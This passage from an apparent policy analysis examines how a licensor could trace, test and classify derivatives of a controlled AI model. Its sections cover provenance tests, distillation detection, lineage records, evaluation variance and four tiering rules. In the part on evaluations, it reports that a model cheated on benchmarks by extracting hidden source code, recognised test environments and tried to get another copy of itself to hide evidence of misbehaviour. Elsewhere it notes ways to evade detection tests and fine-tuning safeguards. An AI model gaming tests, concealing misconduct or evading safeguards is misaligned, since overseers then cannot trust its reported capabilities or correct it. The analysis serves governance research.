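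The two developers set that threshold high because they considered a false accusation worse than a missed derivative. A licensor worried about dangerous models might prefer a lower threshold, but at 0.5 the tool would have flagged at least one unrelated pair, which scored 0.66.

The tool can also work out the recipe of many merged models. Most merging methods give each number in the new model a value close to a weighted average of the numbers at the same position in its parents:

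merged value ≈ a₁ × parent 1 + a₂ × parent 2 + …, where the shares a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1

The parents of a merged model are usually fine-tuned copies of one base model and therefore nearly identical, so the tool subtracts the base and estimates each parent's share from what remains. For a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not certify the model as a merge because the merging method had added too much noise. The result also depends on the user supplying the right candidate parents. When the true parent of another model was missing from the list, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent.

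The tool also failed to match a model built by extending a known parent from 32 layers to 48. It mislabelled one very light fine-tune as a quantised copy, and a copy quantised to four bits can look like a light fine-tune. A licensor needs to tell the two apart, because a light fine-tune may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

### Testing from answers alone

If the suspect model runs on its developer's servers, a licensor without the power to demand the weights can only send it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation:

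1. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a group of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token of each answer.
2. The tester calculates how often the suspect's token matches the possible parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
3. The test reports a derivative only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

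The controls are necessary because any two models that write English will sometimes choose the same word. Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tests. With only 300 prompts, the same gap would arise by chance about once in nine tests, so the result would not count as a match.

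On benchmarks with more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the derivatives the test reported at 3,000 prompts were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of all real derivatives (its recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up slight similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four random controls, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. Two coding models tend to agree with each other, so a test that uses only general-purpose models as controls can mistake their shared speciality for shared ancestry.

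The test's accuracy also depends on how the tester queries the suspect model. Chat products wrap each question in a template with hidden instructions and formatting. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the 2025 test on models queried as their developers recommend, often with a chat template. The test scored 0.556 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of related and unrelated pairs and 0.5 is guessing. With no templates, it scored 0.988. A licensor testing a commercial service usually can't remove the template.

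Zhang and colleagues instead compare the models' mistakes. They look for multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong and to which an unrelated model doesn't give the same wrong answer, then check whether the suspected derivative makes the same errors. On 40 questions selected for Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned derivative gave the same answer as Qwen 39 times, and an unrelated model did so 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones, with each check taking 38 seconds.

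Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem when most of the models tested do not come from a controlled parent. If a licensor checked 10,000 models and 100 of them came from a controlled parent, it would find about 88 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 others, so more than half of the flagged models would be false matches. Zhang and colleagues say that such scores should never be the only basis for enforcement. Both answer-based tests also depend on nobody having altered the model to evade them. The newer one draws its questions from a public set, so a developer could retrain a model to answer those questions differently.

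### Tracing a distilled model to its teacher

A distilled model trained from scratch contains none of its teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent by definition. The benchmark for the multiple-choice method includes distilled models, but groups each with the model its developer started from. One is a Mistral model trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. The method passes if it links that model to Mistral, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the method could find the teacher.

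According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), identifying a student model's teacher from the student alone is very difficult. It becomes feasible if the tester also has an earlier version of the student, because the tester can then see which model's answers the later version has moved towards. A government, unlike a rival company, could require a developer to hand over the earlier version.

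Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on correct answers from other sources. They then check which group the suspect model resembles in how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. In a preliminary study, the method detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The study used only one teacher and one base model for the students, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work on an unknown student, which might have been trained on a mix of answers from several teachers.

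A developer can make detection easier by watermarking its model's answers. The watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from a secret list, and a student trained on enough of the answers may acquire the same preference. Earlier schemes often had to make the teacher's answers noticeably worse before the student picked up the mark. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a better trade-off between answer quality and detectability from choosing the words most likely to influence the student's training. Answers that customers collected before watermarking began remain unmarked. *Watermark Basins* (2026) lists several things that weaken detection, including rewriting the teacher's answers before training on them and fine-tuning the student afterwards.

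Some developers also plant a secret question and answer in a model's weights to identify later copies. In *DNF* (2026), a fingerprint called HashChain disappeared after two short rounds of fine-tuning, while another, IF, survived every time. *DNF* also found that IF held up fairly well after merging, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging quickly erased a version of it. The two teams merged different models, so a fingerprint that survives merging in one pair of models may not survive it in another.

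### Signed records and registries

Developers could keep a lineage record as they build a model, in case tests can't recover its history later. The record would name the parent models and describe each change, including the data and computation used. It would also contain a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer would sign the record with a private digital key. Anyone could then check that the file matches the record and that the holder of the key signed it. A registry would store these records and link each model to its parents.

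The signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. A developer could sign a record claiming to have trained a stolen model from scratch, and the signature would be valid. The record would still help an investigator, because it would tie a named company to a specific claim that a weight test could contradict. In 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model had a correlation of 0.927 with that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the connection, and Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

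Honest developers would have to file a record for each new version and keep their signing keys safe. Some could not complete the record because the models they started from had no recorded history. Hugging Face has an optional field for a model's parent, but nobody verifies the entries. Horwitz and colleagues, whose work Bin Adil and Aamir cite, found that more than 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent.

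Under a voluntary system, a dishonest developer does best by leaving the parent-model field blank. The modelDNA tool raises a warning only when the evidence contradicts an explicit claim, so a model with no stated parent never triggers one. A licensor could remove that advantage by putting models without a record in a higher tier, but this would also penalise the many hobbyists who never filled in the field.

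For distillation, the developer of the teacher model may have the best record, since its logs show who bought large numbers of answers. But it must still have those logs when the student model appears, which could easily be months after the student's developer collected the training data. Anthropic retains traffic with Fable 5 for 30 days.

### One model with several scores

Knowing a derivative's parent narrows down what it might be able to do, but a licensor still has to measure the rest. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different answers from one set of data:

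| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often cheating happens.

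If a licensor had set a tier boundary at 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it by the usual method and above it by the other two. Which count is right depends partly on the danger that concerns the licensor. An exploit is little evidence of whether a model can do honest programming work, but a licensor worried about hacking would have good reason to take it seriously.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change a high estimate. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

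The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100:

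| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

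With the same weights, the score ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. The model did better with no reasoning than with a little. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The standard set-up is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same support. A licensor has a different purpose and should use the strongest set-up a recipient could realistically build. For a model on its developer's servers, the developer's own features are a reasonable guide to that set-up. For a model with open weights, better supporting software or better attacks can make an old score too low.

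### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Deliberate underperformance would make it look less capable, and a licensor might then put a dangerous model in a low tier. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised and reasoned about the test environment, but did not report that the model had held back. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

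METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI had avoided training the model in ways that would encourage it to hide its intentions there. A licensor testing a derivative from an unknown developer has no such assurance, but it could compare the derivative with its parent. If a lightly fine-tuned model fails tasks that the parent handled easily, and nothing in its training explains the loss, the licensor has reason to doubt the low score.

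### What it would cost to test every derivative

The 12 ARC Prize runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or about $358,500 in total, and they cover only one benchmark, which measures no particular danger. If a licensor's full re-evaluation needed five tests at similar prices, each under two set-ups, the runs would cost roughly $173,000 to $498,000. If experts also spent 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards, as outside testers did with Fable 5, the total would be about $320,000 to $650,000, assuming they charged $150 an hour. A small model would cost much less to run, but the experts' time would still cost $150,000.

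Nobody knows how many derivatives exist. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, but that figure includes original models and omits derivatives that were never uploaded there. If the finding that 60% of repositories name no parent still holds, fewer than 1.2 million name one.

A licensor could plausibly scan all 2.9 million repositories for origin. At two minutes each, the scans would take one computer about 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days, if the tool could read every file. Errors would be a bigger problem than time. The tool found no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%, which could mean some 81,000 false matches across the site. Full capability tests on that scale are not feasible, since re-evaluating only 1% of the repositories, at $150,000 each, would cost about $4.4 billion.

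A licensor therefore has to choose which models to test, and it could start with those whose parents are already in a high tier. METR used a parent's results in a similar way when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, and it judged that the new model was such a step, with no critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. A new time-horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes fitted the existing trend. Relying on a parent's results saves a great deal of work, but the assessor has to know what the developer changed.

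A licensor that used origin to decide which models to test first would also test distilled models last. If a developer trained a model from scratch on a dangerous model's answers, a scan of the weights would show no relation between the two. The licensor would then have no reason to test the new model early unless the developer disclosed where the answers came from or someone noticed what the model could do.

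## The classification rules compared on the same six derivatives

Even a licensor that could trace and test every derivative would need a rule for turning the results into tiers. Classification by origin, threshold, function and presumption can put the same model in different tiers. Applying all four rules to imaginary derivatives helps show where each goes wrong, because only imaginary derivatives have dangers that are known in advance.

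### Six derivatives of one parent

Take a closed model whose training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A licensor has put its weights in the higher of two tiers because, once someone removes the safeguards, the model can give serious help with making a nerve agent. Some licensed customers hold copies of the weights. Customers and outsiders make six derivatives:

- Quantised copy: a customer stores the parent's weights at four bits each. The copy loses very little ability.
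- Customer-service fine-tune: a retailer spends 10^20 operations training the parent on polite replies to complaints. The model still knows its chemistry, and it now refuses dangerous requests less often.
- Specialist fine-tune: a chemical company spends 10^21 operations training the parent on unpublished process data. The model becomes better at chemistry than the parent.
- Distilled student: a start-up trains a small model from scratch, with 10^24 operations, on the parent's answers. Many of them concern chemistry, and the student can give the same dangerous help.
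- Merge: a research group averages the parent with a compatible open-weight model and gives the parent a 10% share. The result can no longer give the dangerous help.
- System: an engineer connects the merge to two open-weight models and to software that plans chemical syntheses. None of the parts is dangerous alone, but together they are.

The merge belongs in the lower tier and the other five belong in the higher one. The licensor doesn't know this.

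### What each rule gets right and wrong

In the table, the origin rule puts anything that contains the parent's weights in the parent's tier. The threshold is 10^26 cumulative training operations. The function rule depends on a test of how much help a model gives with nerve agents. Under the presumption, every derivative of a higher-tier model stays in that tier until its maker shows it can't give such help.

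| Derivative | Origin | Threshold | Function | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Customer-service fine-tune | Right | Right | Too lax if testers leave the safeguards on | Right |
| Specialist fine-tune | Right | Right, but only because of the parent | Right if the test covers the new skill | Right |
| Distilled student | Cannot be applied, since it contains none of the parent's weights | Too lax | Right if anyone thinks to test it | Cannot be applied unless the parent is known |
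| Merge | Too strict | Too strict if the parent's training counts | Right | Too strict until the group proves its case |
| System | Right, but only because it contains the merge | Cannot be applied, since a system has no training total | Too lax if testers try each part alone | Right, unless the merge has already been released |

The origin rule put airliners containing a QRS-11 sensor under munitions control, and it also governs genes specific to listed viruses. It works well for copies and fine-tunes because they nearly always keep the parent's capabilities. It controls the merge for containing part of the parent, just as it would control a harmless organism for containing one gene from a listed virus. It classifies the system correctly only by chance, because an equally dangerous system built only from open-weight models would contain nothing from the parent.

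The threshold comes from ECCN 4E091, the US entry on model weights that BIS has removed. It gives the same result for the retailer's model and the chemical company's. If training the parent had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, both fine-tunes would have been free to export, although one is better at chemistry than the parent. Under the EU's one-third test, neither company would have new duties.

Whether the threshold covers the student depends on whether the parent's compute counts toward the student's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models used for distillation. Counting the parent's 1.2 × 10^26 operations would put the student over the threshold, but it would also put over a student that had learned only French spelling from the same parent.

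The function rule, which US laboratory rules use to exempt weakened organisms, is the only one that could classify all six derivatives correctly, but most of its correct classifications depend on how the tester works. A cheaper version would compare each derivative with its parent and require a full test only if something important had changed. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a comparison for the EU's AI Act. It measures differences in the two models' capability profiles or in their answers to individual questions, or uses proxies such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning.

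The choice of questions would matter a great deal here. The retailer's fine-tune changes the tone of almost every answer without changing the chemistry, while the chemical company's fine-tune might change few answers outside chemistry. A comparison based on general questions could therefore require a full test for the retailer's model but not for the chemical company's.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips belong on the control list, and the fourth rule copies that approach. It protects well against derivatives with a known parent, but it burdens the research group. The start-up can easily avoid the presumption by saying nothing about where its training data came from.

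*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that a criterion for regulating modified models should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many developers. None of the four rules meets all of these requirements. The threshold rule is the easiest to measure and the function rule tracks risk best, so a licensor would probably combine rules, using origin to decide what to test and function to decide the tier.

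### Errors among 10,000 derivatives

Suppose a licensor tests 10,000 derivatives, of which 100 (1%) belong in the higher tier. If the test finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it finds 90 dangerous models, misses 10, and flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

That share depends heavily on how common dangerous derivatives are, which nobody knows. The table keeps the test the same and assumes that an expert spends 40 hours reviewing each flagged model:

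| Share that belongs in the higher tier | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Review hours per dangerous model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | About 500 | 1.8% | 2,260 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15.4% | 260 |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 48.6% | 82 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 66.7% | 60 |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, so the licensor needs almost as many reviewers when dangerous models are rare. If a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, the licensor needs about 15 reviewers at a base rate of 1% and 13 at 0.1%. For a million derivatives at 1%, it would need more than 1,400. Williams and colleagues foresee a similar shortage if many more companies have to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. There may not be enough qualified people to write them, and regulators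 would have less time to read each one.

If the developers of all 495 wrongly flagged models appealed and a panel decided ten cases a week, the last developer would wait almost a year for a decision. By then it might have replaced the model, which would make winning worth little. Nobody would appeal to have a model moved to a higher tier, so the ten dangerous models in the lower tier would stay there until someone retested them or misused one.

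A second test would remove most of the wrong flags. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, it would clear all but about 25 of the 495 harmless models and confirm 81 of the 90 dangerous ones. About 77% of the remaining flags would be right, but total misses would rise from 10 to 19. In practice the gain would be smaller, because similar tests may misclassify the same models.

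The licensor could instead test only derivatives known to come from a higher-tier parent. Suppose there are 500 of these and 80 are dangerous. The test finds 72 and wrongly flags 21, so again about 77% of flags are correct, and the licensor has run 500 tests instead of 10,000. But it misses eight dangerous models that it tested and 20 that it didn't test. Those 20 could include distilled models whose makers never named the teacher model.

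### Conditions for reliable classification

A licensor could classify derivatives reliably if six conditions held. Each is written here as something it could check, with figures that would have to be set for each hazard:

1. Lineage is known. A record names every parent and the source of any training data that another model wrote, and tests of the weights find no parent that the record leaves out.
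2. The hazard has a name and a measure. The licensor publishes the task, the set-up and the score that puts a model in the higher tier, and two laboratories that test the same model agree on its tier.
3. There is a bound on what cheap changes can add. Skilled attackers with a stated budget, say $100,000, fail to push a lower-tier model over the boundary.
4. The licensor gets notice of changes. If it arranges disguised modifications as a check, the responsible company detects and reports nearly all of them within a set number of days.
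5. Someone controls the copies. In a trial withdrawal, every copy outside the licensor's approved list stops running.
6. The tier accounts for foreseeable combinations. Testers connect the model to the tools and open-weight models that its users could obtain, and they repeat the test when much better ones appear.

The rules don't all need the same conditions:

| Condition | Origin | Threshold | Function | Presumption |
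|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known lineage | Always | Always, for cumulative totals | No, though it helps in choosing what to test | Always |
| Named and measurable hazard | Once, to place the parent | Once, to choose the figure | Always | Always, so that makers know what to disprove |
| Bound on cheap changes | If the parent is in the lower tier | Always | Always | After a release to the lower tier |
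| Notice of changes | No, since the tier passes on automatically | Always | Always | After a release to the lower tier |
| Control over copies | To correct a mistake | To correct a mistake | To correct a mistake | To correct a mistake |
| Foreseeable combinations | If the parts come from lower-tier parents | Always | Always | After a release to the lower tier |

The origin and presumption rules need less because they leave most derivatives in the higher tier. A licensor that chooses either rule accepts more errors like the one about the merge.

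Lineage records are poor. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. The paper advises companies to treat a missing declaration as a sign of legal risk. A licensor could also treat it as a sign of possible distillation, but would then suspect more than nine in ten models on Hugging Face.

Naming the hazard is partly a political choice. The advocacy group ARI (2026) complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill with more specific criteria. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in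 damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone would still have to decide which test score makes that harm foreseeable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that making legal duties depend on a dangerous ability gives developers a reason not to look for such abilities or disclose them. A licensor can reduce this problem by requiring the test whatever the developer expects it to show, and by having someone other than the developer run it.

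The closest existing example of a bound on cheap changes is OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss model, which found what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could add. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers build in "buffers", safety margins that allow for likely modifications. They also mention forbidding customers to fine-tune with more than, for instance, 10% of the original compute unless the developer makes extra checks. That limit would not have stopped either of the two fine-tunes in the example. For the parent model, 10% is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 12,000 times what the chemical company used.

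A developer that hosts fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data, so it could notice the chemical company's project before it was complete. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service to follow harmful instructions, evading both the data inspection and the classifiers that check requests and answers. The fourth condition therefore requires a trial with disguised changes rather than a promise to report.

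Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer relies on their goodwill to hear about changes or sharing. A licence could require them to notify the developer, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, which generally let people change and share a model without doing so. The paper adds that what counts as a derivative work is less clear for models than for software. Possible derivatives include a model's outputs, student models trained on those outputs, and systems that combine several models.

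The condition on combinations is the hardest to keep satisfying. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a powerful agent that contains no secret information about biological threats and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own test. A licensor can test the pair if one developer owns both, but it can't test a model in combination with systems that don't exist yet.

### Licensing developers instead

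Because reliable classification requires so much, a licensor might do better to license the companies that make models and leave the derivatives unclassified. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that existing frameworks for frontier AI agree on much of what developers should do but differ on what to govern. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) Their sample text imposes duties on companies that spend, or plan to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They leave the duties open, which could range from only publishing information about a company's riskiest activities to inspections and operating licences like those of a nuclear power plant.

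Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument on a comparison of medicines and banks. American regulators approve individual drugs, because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped riskier. They supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a model's danger depends on its developer's security, monitoring and other models.

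This approach removes the question of when a changed model counts as a new one, because a developer's legal duties would be the same whether it called the result an upgrade, a new model or a system. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency found in the models it was training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. If the parent model's developer had made all six derivatives itself, the same duties would cover them all, including the system that the training threshold can't classify.

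This would avoid a problem with the EU rules. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define an AI model, so it is unclear which modified models are covered and who their provider is.

The idea has some support. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's bill builds on a framework that would apply only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This framework is a hybrid because it still depends on model size. An article in Lawfare proposes an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court, which would at least give the 495 wrongly flagged developers a way to challenge the decision.

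Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their reply seems right for the largest developers.

Their other objection is much more serious for derivatives. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who can cause harm. The start-up with the distilled student and the engineer with the dangerous system are unlikely to spend close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the largest developers then, and invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict limits on possessing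 models would work without close international cooperation, and they think such limits would endanger personal liberty.

A dispute in July 2026 shows how licensing by company might deal with distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that the Chinese developer Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned within hours that distillation amounting to theft could get a company sanctioned or added to the Entity List.

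The government could put Moonshot on that list without measuring how much of Fable's ability K3 had acquired. The listing would restrict what American companies could supply to Moonshot, but it would come after the model existed and could not recall weights that people had downloaded. The government would also still need evidence of where K3's training data came from, so the listing depends on known lineage as much as the origin rule does.

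### Licensing customers and uses

Williams and colleagues would start by making the parent's developer partly responsible for what its customers do. The developer could vet customers before allowing them to fine-tune, watch for training data about chemical or biological weapons, and cut off customers who break the terms. Modifiers would have direct duties only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach suits the retailer and the chemical company, which get the parent from its developer. It also scales better than testing every derivative, but it would still take effort, since the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Developers that fear punishment for their customers' changes may also forbid harmless ones. In early 2025 Williams and colleagues found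 surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause.

Rules about use go further and can apply without regard to the model itself. The EU already regulates many AI systems this way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a stricter risk tier when someone uses it for a new purpose. The retailer's model could move up a tier if the company began using it to screen job applicants, even if its weights stayed the same.

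Ball and Ramakrishnan think use rules fit frontier risks badly. For example, a tendency to deceive may arise in training, and users have little chance of detecting it. Use rules can also burden far more people. Under a 2025 Texas bill, they argue, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad. That criticism applies more to broad civil rules than to a narrow export control, such as one on chemical weapons work.

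The November 2026 US rule on rented chips is a narrow control of this kind. It depends on who is using how much computing power and leaves the chips' classification unchanged. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter shipping without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission.

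A licensor could attach similar duties to weights. The retailer would need its own licence before receiving the parent, and would have to keep a lineage record and get permission before passing on the parent or anything made from its weights. The licensor would not have to test the customer-service fine-tune while the retailer kept it, but would have to classify it if the retailer asked to publish it. These duties would not apply to the start-up if it had only bought the parent's answers and never held its weights, so the licensor would need separate conditions on large-scale access to the parent's outputs.
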